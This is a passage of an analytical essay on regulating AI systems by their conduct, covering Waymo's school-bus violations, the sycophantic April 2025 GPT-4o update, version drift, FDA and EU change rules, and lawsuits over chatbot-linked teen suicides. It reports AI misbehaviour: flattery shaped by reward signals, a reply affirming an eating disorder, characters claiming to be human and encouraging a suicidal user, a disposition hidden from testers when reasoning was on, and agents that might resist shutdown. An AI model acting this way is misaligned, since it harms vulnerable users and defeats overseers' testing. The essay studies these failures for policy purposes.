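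The best measure would be the share of stopped buses that a driver passes illegally. In a statement that Shepardson quotes, Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week and that its safety around them is "superior to human drivers". NHTSA has asked the company how many stopped buses each of its cars has met, which would supply Waymo's half of the comparison. The other half would require counting how often people stop. Five human drivers failed to stop on East Oltorf Street, so the human rate may not be hard to beat.

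### What a ticket does to a fleet

Waymo's first 25 tickets in Austin cost it about $7,500 in total. That autumn its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, so the fines can hardly have influenced anyone's decision. The other things that make a ticket work on a person also change:

| | One human driver | Waymo's fleet |
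|---|---|---|
| **Fine** | Comes out of the driver's own pocket | Too small for the company to notice |
| **Shame** | The driver may feel it | The cars feel none, but the company may worry about its reputation |
| **Licence** | A court can suspend one person's | A regulator can stop every car in the state at once |
| **Correction** | The driver changes her own habits | Engineers change the software in every car |
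| **Evidence** | What she says, and perhaps a video | Video, software versions and the car's own predictions |

A ticket may still be useful to a fleet's owner as a fault report. Each $300 ticket recorded where and when a car had gone wrong, which Waymo's engineers needed to know. It is unclear how much the tickets contributed to the fix. According to Waymo's recall report, the company's own monitoring found the first case three days before the first citation it linked to the fault. But Pickford says that Waymo rejected the district's concerns at a November meeting and issued its software update afterwards. NHTSA had also opened an investigation on 17 October, about two weeks before Waymo decided to speed up the fix.

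NHTSA could demand much more information than a traffic officer can. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply, for every incident, video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it. The agency also asked for the software version, the car's planned path, its predictions of what other road users would do, and a brief explanation of the decision. Refusing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

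A Waymo is easier to examine than a human driver, just as a hiring model is easier to examine than a recruiter. Waymo's engineers could trace the school bus fault to a wrong prediction about who was blocking whom. A human driver who did the same thing might say she thought the bus was waving her on, but she might be wrong about what she had thought. No officer can obtain a recording of what she expected the bus to do. However, the explanation of a Waymo's fault comes from the company under investigation. Waymo's account of the August release is probably true, but it left many violations unexplained.

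### A ticket in Texas and none in California

Austin could ticket Waymo because a city ordinance sends the citation to the vehicle's registered owner, whether or not anyone is driving, and Waymo owns its cars. A 2017 state law also treats the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator for the purpose of traffic rules.

Texas had barred cities from regulating driverless cars, so the district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, and Waymo refused. Since the end of May 2026, a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which the state can withdraw, before its driverless cars may carry passengers. The company must also certify in writing that the cars can obey traffic law.

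On 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had allegedly made an illegal U-turn and found nobody in the driver's seat. They could not issue a citation, so they contacted the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. The officers had seen the U-turn and knew who ran the car. They lacked only a rule naming someone to receive the ticket, and a legislature can write such a rule without knowing how the car makes decisions.

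California's legislature had in fact already written one, which came into force on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the manufacturer of the technology. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves it in the car with the registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to the company's address.
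2. The company must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. If the officer has marked it for priority review, because the driving seemed to put someone at risk of injury, the company has 24 hours.
3. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit to test or run driverless cars.

News reports called these notices tickets, but they carry no fine. The statute sets no specific punishment for the violation and leaves the response to the DMV. According to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, the department says that repeated or severe violations may lead to "incremental enforcement actions", up to the loss of the permit.

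Reporting notices to the DMV suits a fleet better than a $300 fine does. One illegal U-turn is little evidence about a company's software, but 30 at similar junctions in a month would suggest a shared fault. An officer in San Bruno who sees only one of them could not know about the others, but the DMV can if companies forward their notices. The obvious weakness is that companies must report themselves, which is presumably why a late notice can put a company's permit at risk under the memo.

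The DMV used its permit power to bar Waymo from every freeway in the state from 11 November 2026, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. A video showed another trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that there was no collision.

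Waymo had already tried once to fix the construction-zone problem, recalling 3,871 vehicles in June, according to NHTSA. NHTSA's recall report (2026) records that the company had restricted its freeway driving until it found the cause, began updating the software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Less than five months later, its cars were entering closed construction zones again.

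The DMV's order did not depend on why this had happened, and it ended the conduct on California's freeways the day it took effect. Waymo then stopped using freeways in the rest of the country too (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The order was also narrower than the usual suspension of a person's licence, because Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

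### One error and one correction

The August release gave more than 3,000 cars the same flaw, whereas a human driver's bad habits affect only her own driving. It also made the fleet's earlier record a poorer guide to how the cars would behave around school buses. But Waymo needed only 12 days to change all of them. No authority could correct the thousands of people who pass Austin's school buses each year in that way. It has to catch them one at a time, and every year there are new drivers who have never had a ticket.

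Whether this is a good trade depends on how soon someone notices the fault and how much harm it does before then. Austin was a favourable case on both counts. Every bus had cameras, and the faulty cars often passed slowly, with their pedestrian detection still working. None of them hit a child, although one drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. If the first sign of a shared fault is a death, the speed of the correction will matter less to the victim's family. In a district without cameras, Waymo might have been the only one to know about the fault.

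Waymo says it has 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, according to its chief safety officer, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. This is the company's own figure, but Adie Tomer, who studies transport at the Brookings Institution, told The Texas Tribune that the fatality rate of driverless cars is already much lower. If they are right, the district's demand might have done more harm than good, because it would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day, and many of their passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead.

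That is a good reason not to suspend a whole fleet over a fault that has injured nobody, but a poor one for tolerating the fault. A driver cannot get out of a school-bus ticket by showing that she has never hit anyone. A fleet with an excellent average can also do badly in one particular situation. Regulators can restrict a fleet in one situation and leave it alone elsewhere, as California did with freeways. A rule for school buses could require a driverless car to stay where it is until the stop arm folds in, whatever a remote assistant says.

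Waymo described its November fix as a change of priorities. The software would no longer put getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus. In the terms of the wider debate, this is a very small change in what the system values, and no statute had to prescribe it. Texas law required only that a vehicle stop and remain stopped, and left Waymo to work out what its software had to prioritize. This supports the hidden-motives reply, but this approach was possible because the rule is so definite that a camera can show when a car has broken it. Compliance with much of the law that applies to other AI systems, such as a duty to give a client suitable advice, is far harder to check.

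## GPT-4o: an update that changed a model already in use

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that people were using in ChatGPT with one meant to have a more intuitive personality. By 27 April, the company could see that the new version was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

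OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had not told them about the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

Cameras caught Waymo's robotaxis passing school buses, but they cannot detect flattery. When people cannot check each act, they usually rely on how the agent has behaved before, and an update can immediately make that record outdated.

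### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training most fully. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

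The new version generally did well on OpenAI's automted tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No launch test measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and user response and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

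OpenAI's Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged flattery. A statute requiring AI systems to be candid would therefore have added little to the company's own rules. OpenAI lacked a test that showed whether the new version complied with them.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add such a test and to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to announce subtle updates and describe their known limitations. Complaints and embarrassment produced these promises within a week, without a court order, and before the lawsuits involving GPT-4o.

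### Where law relies on a record

A new driver in Britain loses her licence if she collects six penalty points in her first two years, while an experienced driver can usually collect eleven in three years without a ban. American hospitals must check a national database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions before they let a doctor practise there, and again every two years. A judge who gives a thief probation uses the thief's record to predict how he will behave over the next year or two. Repeat offenders get longer sentences partly because their earlier crimes make another seem more likely.

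Private arrangements work the same way. An employer calls a bookkeeper's previous manager before trusting her with the accounts, and an insurer charges a roofing company less if few of its workers have been hurt.

None of this requires reading anyone's mind, so it is some of the best evidence for the hidden-motives reply. But it is useful only if whoever earned the record is also the one who will act, just as a bookkeeper's reference is useful only if she is the one who does the job.

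### What 300,000 clean conversations prove

Suppose a developer tests a model in 300,000 conversations and finds no failures. If the model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *95% upper bound* is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%, and at any higher rate the chance is less than 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*.

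For 300,000 conversations the bound is 1 in 100,000. That is a good record, but it still allows for a lot of harm. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 5,000 failures a week.

The calculation also requires that the trials be independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tester recognise a failure. Testers can easily overcount independent trials. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, puts each question to a model in six wordings but counts the six as one unit, because the answers are correlated. If the developer's 300,000 conversations were 50,000 questions in six wordings each, the bound could be as high as 6 in 100,000. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had a worse problem, because nobody was scoring for flattery and so no number of clean trials could rule it out.

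Now suppose the developer replaces the model. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, defines the drift between two versions as the probability, *D*, that they produce different outcomes for the same request. The new version can fail only on requests where the old one failed too, or where the two differ. Its failure rate is therefore at most the old rate plus *D*:

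| What the tester knows about the new version | Upper bound on failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| It behaves identically | 1 |
| It differs on at most 1 request in 10,000 | 11 |
| It matched the old version on all of 10,000 test requests | 31 |
| Nothing | 100,000 |

The last row means that the old record sets no limit at all. The row above it is little better. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 matching outcomes show only that *D* is probably below 30 in 100,000, and adding the old bound gives 31. But if the old version handled those 10,000 requests correctly, so did the new one, and 10,000 clean trials of the new version give a bound of 30 without using the 300,000 earlier conversations.

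This is a worst case because it treats every difference as a possible failure. An engineer who knows that an update only changed how the model writes dates has good reason to expect little drift. But her confidence comes from understanding the update, and OpenAI's staff also thought they understood theirs. The measure also compares only types of outcome, such as answering or declining to answer, so a flattering answer counts the same as a frank one. *RADE* recommends scoring the content separately for this reason.

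An insurer or regulator could judge the developer's record of updates instead. Each update then counts as one trial, however many conversations follow it, so the numbers are small. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Five harmless updates in a row would be compatible with a 45% chance that the next one does harm. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 60%, but it is inaccurate for so few trials.)

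### How much versions differ

How much of an old record survives therefore depends on how much models change in practice. The 2026 measurements vary a great deal.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated 82% of a small sample worth accepting. The next four versions, the last from September, accepted 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%. Human reviews of the same papers were favourable 31% of the time. In a larger random sample of 183 papers, the acceptance rates of the February and September versions differed by 52 percentage points, and those of two Gemini versions differed by 53 points on 60 papers. Random variation between runs cannot explain these gaps, since running the same version twice on the small sample changed at most five verdicts. OpenAI's models were steadier, accepting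 between 0% and 29% in every generation.

The rankings that the February and September versions of Claude gave the papers agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.73. A conference that used the model only to rank papers would have lost fairly little by updating, but one that accepted every paper above a fixed score would have gone from accepting most papers to rejecting nearly all of them. An employer that uses a fixed cut-off score for job applicants runs the same risk.

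A model can also change without getting a new name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested models on conversations with a simulated user who was sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. In a benchmark from August 2025, the GPT-5 model that OpenAI offered to developers showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as challenging it. In October the researchers tested the model available under the same name and found roughly the reverse. GPT-4o had hardly changed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts and an AI grader, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The change was an improvement, but anyone relying on the August results would have been wrong about the October model.

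Newer versions are often better overall, but the improvement isn't steady. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored flattery in three generations of Gemini and found that the middle one flattered most, with averages of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that in three families of Chinese models, the gap between writing code that works and writing code that is secure widened in the middle versions before it narrowed. An update can also improve one behaviour and worsen another. Across three GPT generations, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found that models got better at recognising a user in crisis and slightly worse at giving safe advice. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal warning sign for which answers an update will make worse.

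This problem appeared soon after ChatGPT's release. Kaplan recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks.

Kaplan's experiments show how retesting can miss a change. Kaplan further trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A regulator who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have passed a model whose disposition had changed. A company that later switched off reasoning to save money would have exposed its customers to the worse answers. Kaplan caused this change on purpose, so the experiment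 does not show how often ordinary updates cause similar changes.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they significantly change a device. This requirement works poorly for software that improves every few months. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in December 2022, the FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan*, and the maker does not need to apply again for later changes that fit the plan.

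FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their effects. Suppose the maker of a program that flags suspicious moles in photographs wants to retrain it for a new type of camera. The plan might require the retrained program to catch at least as many melanomas as the old one on a fixed set of pictures. If it catches fewer, the maker cannot release it under the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains when a change still requires a new submission.

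A maker can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The statute also requires this comparison to use only the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that the maker later changed under a plan. Otherwise, a series of small changes could lead to a device quite unlike anything the FDA had examined.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, and another after a *substantial modification*. Under *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, a system counts as new and should be assessed again if a change may affect its compliance or alters its purpose. Changes that result from a system's continued learning are exempt if the company planned them and the original assessment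 covered them.

These rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European think tank CERRE, reports an agreement to delay them until late 2027 or 2028, and the EU adopted the amending law in July 2026. CERRE also describes cases that will be hard to decide, such as a vendor replacing the general-purpose model inside its hiring program with a newer one. Guo's results suggest that this could change most of the program's verdicts. Whether the vendor needs a new assessment may depend on how broadly its previous assessment described future changes, so vendors have an incentive to describe them broadly.

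In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to score patients' risk before surgery and another to set off alarms on the ward. An update makes the risk scores more accurate. The alarm program relies on those scores, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

General-purpose chatbots are even harder, because they usually have no assessed purpose to use as a baseline. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has discussed measuring changes in behaviour directly to help decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one.

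An approved plan might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. OpenAI would have had to describe the thumbs-up signal beforehand, and a reviewer might have asked what sort of answers people reward. But the plan would have stopped the update only if someone had thought to include a test that the update failed. A plan that forbade a new version from flattering users more than the last one did would be a modest concession to those who want law to specify AI values, since it would set one disposition and leave the others to the developer.

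### People and companies change too

People also change. Frontotemporal dementia can lead a scrupulous bookkeeper to shoplift. A company can change faster. After a takeover, new managers can get rid of a factory's safety staff in a month while its name stays the same. The law has ways of dealing with such changes. American airline captains aged forty or over need a new medical certificate every six months, and a buyer generally needs a regulator's permission to take control of a bank. In most American states, a company's injury record still counts for insurance purposes under a new owner unless the work also changes.

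A model is in one way much easier to deal with than a person or a company, because the developer can keep the old version. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, whereas an employer cannot return a bookkeeper to the way they were five years ago. A developer can also test the old and new versions on the same million requests before release, and a conference could repeat Guo's comparison before switching models.

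Outsiders can seldom do this reliably. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model answering requests is the one in its published safety tests. One DeepSeek model name covered ten releases in nineteen months. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid or may discourage independent testing. The obstacle is not mainly technical. The hosting service Replicate keeps old versions available and labels each version with a code computed from its contents, which a tester can use to confirm that a version is exactly the one tested before. A legislature could require other companies to do the same.

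Keeping a model's parameters is not quite enough, because the software around the model also affects its behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model version that was supposed to stay unchanged behaved differently in August than in June. In June it had reasoned before 59% of its answers. When the researchers tried to recover that behaviour, it reasoned before every answer. A useful archive would therefore also have to include the model's instructions and settings.

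An updated model differs from a company after a takeover mostly in how fast the change happens. In both cases a different decision-maker can act under the same name, and regulators who already approve new owners of banks could approve new versions of models where the stakes are high enough. The difference between an updated model and a person is one of kind. An employer can presume that a bookkeeper who was honest on Friday will be honest on Monday, because her memories and habits carry over and serious illness usually shows. Users of GPT-4o could not presume the same that weekend in April, because somebody has to measure how far a new version of a model resembles the old one.

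The developer, however, remains the same through every update. A court can fine it or an insurer can raise its premium whichever version is in use, and either would give it a reason to test the next version more carefully. The hidden-motives reply's claim that sanctions can change later conduct therefore still holds, as long as the sanctions fall on the developer. But a developer adds to its record only one update at a time, and a bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people in two days. The record is a reasonable basis for setting a fine or a premium, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the next version still needs tests of that version.

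## Lawsuits over chatbot deaths: whether damages change how a model is trained to act

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with computer-generated characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024. Over the next fifteen months, the company changed its models, barred children from open-ended chat and agreed to settle. OpenAI faces a similar claim from the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died in April 2025, two weeks before an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

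These cases should show whether damages give a developer a reason to make its next model safer. They also show that retraining the model is only one of several ways a company can avoid being sued again.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

The order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out Garcia's allegations, which the judge had to assume were true at that stage. The app was rated for ages 12 and up. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. Within months he had quit his basketball team and written in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. His human therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

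Character's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies, and some employees worried that people would read too much meaning into its words. The founders left and started Character. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character's model and rehired the founders. Garcia sued Character, its founders and Google.

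Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The defendants answered that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she held the app was a product for claims arising from defects in its design, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

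A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A trained disposition is harder to classify, because the developer chose the training but the result appears only in what the characters write. Conway did not have to decide this question, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Character and Google had agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits without admitting liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

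The parties did not disclose the terms. Even if a settlement compensates a family, other developers may learn very little from it about what such a death would cost them or which part of the design a jury would have faulted.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it about suicidal thoughts. His parents say it often urged him to seek help but also gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family. In August 2025, they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

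Much of their case concerns how OpenAI wanted the model to behave. They allege that the company told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" on the user's part, and that this made it slower to treat a message as a warning sign. They say OpenAI gave it a humanlike manner that encouraged attachment, and removed a safeguard that used to end conversations about suicide. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that nobody acted.

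OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death and argues that his misuse of ChatGPT caused it (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, looked for information elsewhere, and got around the chatbot's warnings by pretending to be writing about a character. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

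Negligence uses an objective standard, so a jury can ask whether a reasonable company would have released this design, and the Raines do not have to prove that ChatGPT wanted anything. They also have unusually good evidence of conduct, because they found their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. A family suing a careless counsellor would seldom have a transcript of every session.

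In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, including the Raines'. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. In October OpenAI faced four new private cases in San Francisco, a proposed class action over children's data, and separate suits by eight state attorneys general, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had already sued in June. The families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December. They include the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

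The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. That accusation gives the company a weaker reason to retrain its models, because it can correct a false claim by withdrawing it. But Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also cite flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make people dependent, and OpenAI could not fix those behaviors by changing its advertisements.

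### What the companies changed

Both companies made substantial changes before any verdict. Some of these changes control who can use the model or what happens to a message before or after the model processes it, while others change how the model itself tends to act.

| | Around the model | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Character.AI** | Crisis-line pop-ups, reminders after an hour's use, message filters, reports for parents, and no open-ended chat for under-18s from November 2025 | A separate model for under-18s, meant to steer away from romantic and other sensitive material |
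| **ChatGPT** | Parental controls, age estimation, and automatic transfer of sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer | Further training of GPT-5 on conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence |

Character's ban was the most drastic of these measures, but it didn't change the characters for anyone over 18. Age-based controls also don't protect adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims among eight of the California cases, and three of the dead were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

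Filters, by contrast, can miss suicidal intent that is not stated outright. In his last messages to the character he loved, Sewell wrote about coming home to it and did not mention death. The character encouraged him. A filter for words about suicide would probably have missed this, though a person who had read the earlier conversations might well have understood. In Adam's case, if his parents are right, the monitoring system worked but nothing happened as a result.

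In October 2025, OpenAI said that after further training, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm. It also said that 91% of the new model's answers met the company's standard on its own automated test, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The lawsuits were not the only reason the companies changed. Character announced its ban the day after two senators introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into both companies that September, and newspapers had covered the deaths at length. But the suits evidently mattered too, since Character announced its first safety measures the week Garcia sued, and OpenAI promised changes the day the Raines sued.

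### From damages to conduct

For damages to change what a model does, a company must expect to pay them and decide to change the model. Its engineers must turn that decision into examples and scores for training. Training must then produce the disposition they wanted, and that disposition must hold in situations the training didn't cover.

An employer who disciplines an employee relies on much the same chain. Suppose a broadband company's call centre worker hears a customer say he can't go on, and keeps selling him an upgrade. The customer is later found dead, his family sues, and the company pays.

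| Link | Employer and worker | Developer and model |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected damages to company decision** | The company wants no more such claims | The same |
| **Decision to training target** | A manager explains in a few sentences what she should have done | Engineers write examples and scoring rules, which may capture the point badly |
| **Target to disposition** | She may ignore the explanation, but she wants to keep her job | Training changes the model directly, though not always as intended |
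| **Disposition to a new situation** | She will probably also stop selling to a caller who says he has stopped taking his insulin | The training may not carry over |

An employer can more easily convey a general lesson in a few words, but a developer has less trouble getting the lesson accepted. An employee may agree to it in a meeting and then carry on as before out of resentment, which a model cannot do. One round of training also applies to every copy of the model.

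*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) argues that the usual tools for controlling an agent, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, were designed for humans. Bonuses and fines work because people want money, and prison works because they want to be free. AI agents do not want these things by default. Developers could train them to, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it acted for someone else, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. This is a serious problem for proposals to give AI agents assets that a court could take away.

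Kolt adds that incentives often target the wrong problem, because many AI failures come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. Monitoring is also hard, because agents work too fast for people to watch. A second AI system could monitor them, but it may have the same faults.

All this is a good argument against punishing a model but a weaker one against fining its developer, because a fine could lead the developer to retrain the model even if the model fears nothing. Kolt quotes the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that deterrence works on a robot only if someone encodes the cost of the penalty in its algorithm. A developer that retrains its model after a lawsuit is attempting something close to that. Kolt still includes liability as one of three principles for governing AI agents, and accepts that developers can examine agents in ways no employer can examine staff,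 for example by building deliberately deceptive agents to test whether safeguards detect them.

The flattering version of GPT-4o had been trained with rewards for answers that pleased people, and it had become good at giving them, so incompetence was not its main problem. If a company expects to pay damages, they are a reasonable way to make it reconsider what it rewards in training.

### Whether the company expects to pay

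A defendant in a negligence case is generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, so opacity seems to help the developer. In a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer might similarly argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular harmful answer because nobody can predict what a neural network will write.

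The better view is that this ignorance often counts against the developer. Courts usually ask whether a harm of that general kind was foreseeable, not whether its details were. A man who takes a dog of unknown temperament to a playground should keep it on a lead because he doesn't know whether it will bite, or which child. A developer is in much the same position if it knows that despairing teenagers use its model but cannot tell how the model will answer them.

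Garcia's lawyers made this argument in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), saying that the harms to young people were foreseeable and that the defendants had a duty to prevent them. The worries at Google in 2021 would have helped them at trial. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users, or more than a million people, talk to ChatGPT about possible suicidal plans in a given week. This estimate strengthens the argument because no developer of a popular chatbot can now say it didn't expect such users.

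The argument has limits. Some harm is foreseeable from almost any new product, and if that were enough for liability, negligence would become strict liability. A jury must still find that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. The argument is also less convincing when a model does a kind of thing nobody had seen before. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee worried that AI would reach solutions no human would anticipate, and that foreseeability tests would fail. Bathaee proposed relaxing the intent and causation requirements for systems that are less transparent and less closely supervised.

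The European Union has chosen to make proof easier. Its new Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026, to products placed on the market after that date. It states outright that software is a product, including AI systems, which American courts are still arguing about. Liability under it does not depend on fault, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as death and physical injury. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but several rules help them:

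- **Disclosure.** Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to produce relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to produce it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Broken safety rules and obvious malfunctions.** The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
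- **Typical damage.** If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Excessive difficulty.** Sometimes a claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, especially because the product is technically complex. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, if she shows that they are likely.

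The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the directive's introductory text, a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

Suppose a mother in Lyon sues over a chatbot that encouraged her daughter to starve herself. She has the conversations and asks for the developer's test results on eating disorders. If the developer withholds them, the court will presume a defect, and the developer must prove that its product was safe enough. If it hands over thousands of pages that no expert can connect to the model's answers, she can rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. Neither rule requires anyone to discover why the model wrote what it did.

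Her case would still not be easy. The same introductory text says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are information too. That argument would lead a European court to the distinction Conway drew between an app's design and its ideas. The developer could also blame an illness her daughter had before using the chatbot, as OpenAI does in Adam's case.

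These rules support the hidden-motives reply, because they let a court decide a case about an opaque product without understanding how it works internally. But a developer that loses on a presumption has to pay damages and may still not know what to fix.

### Whether it pays to retrain

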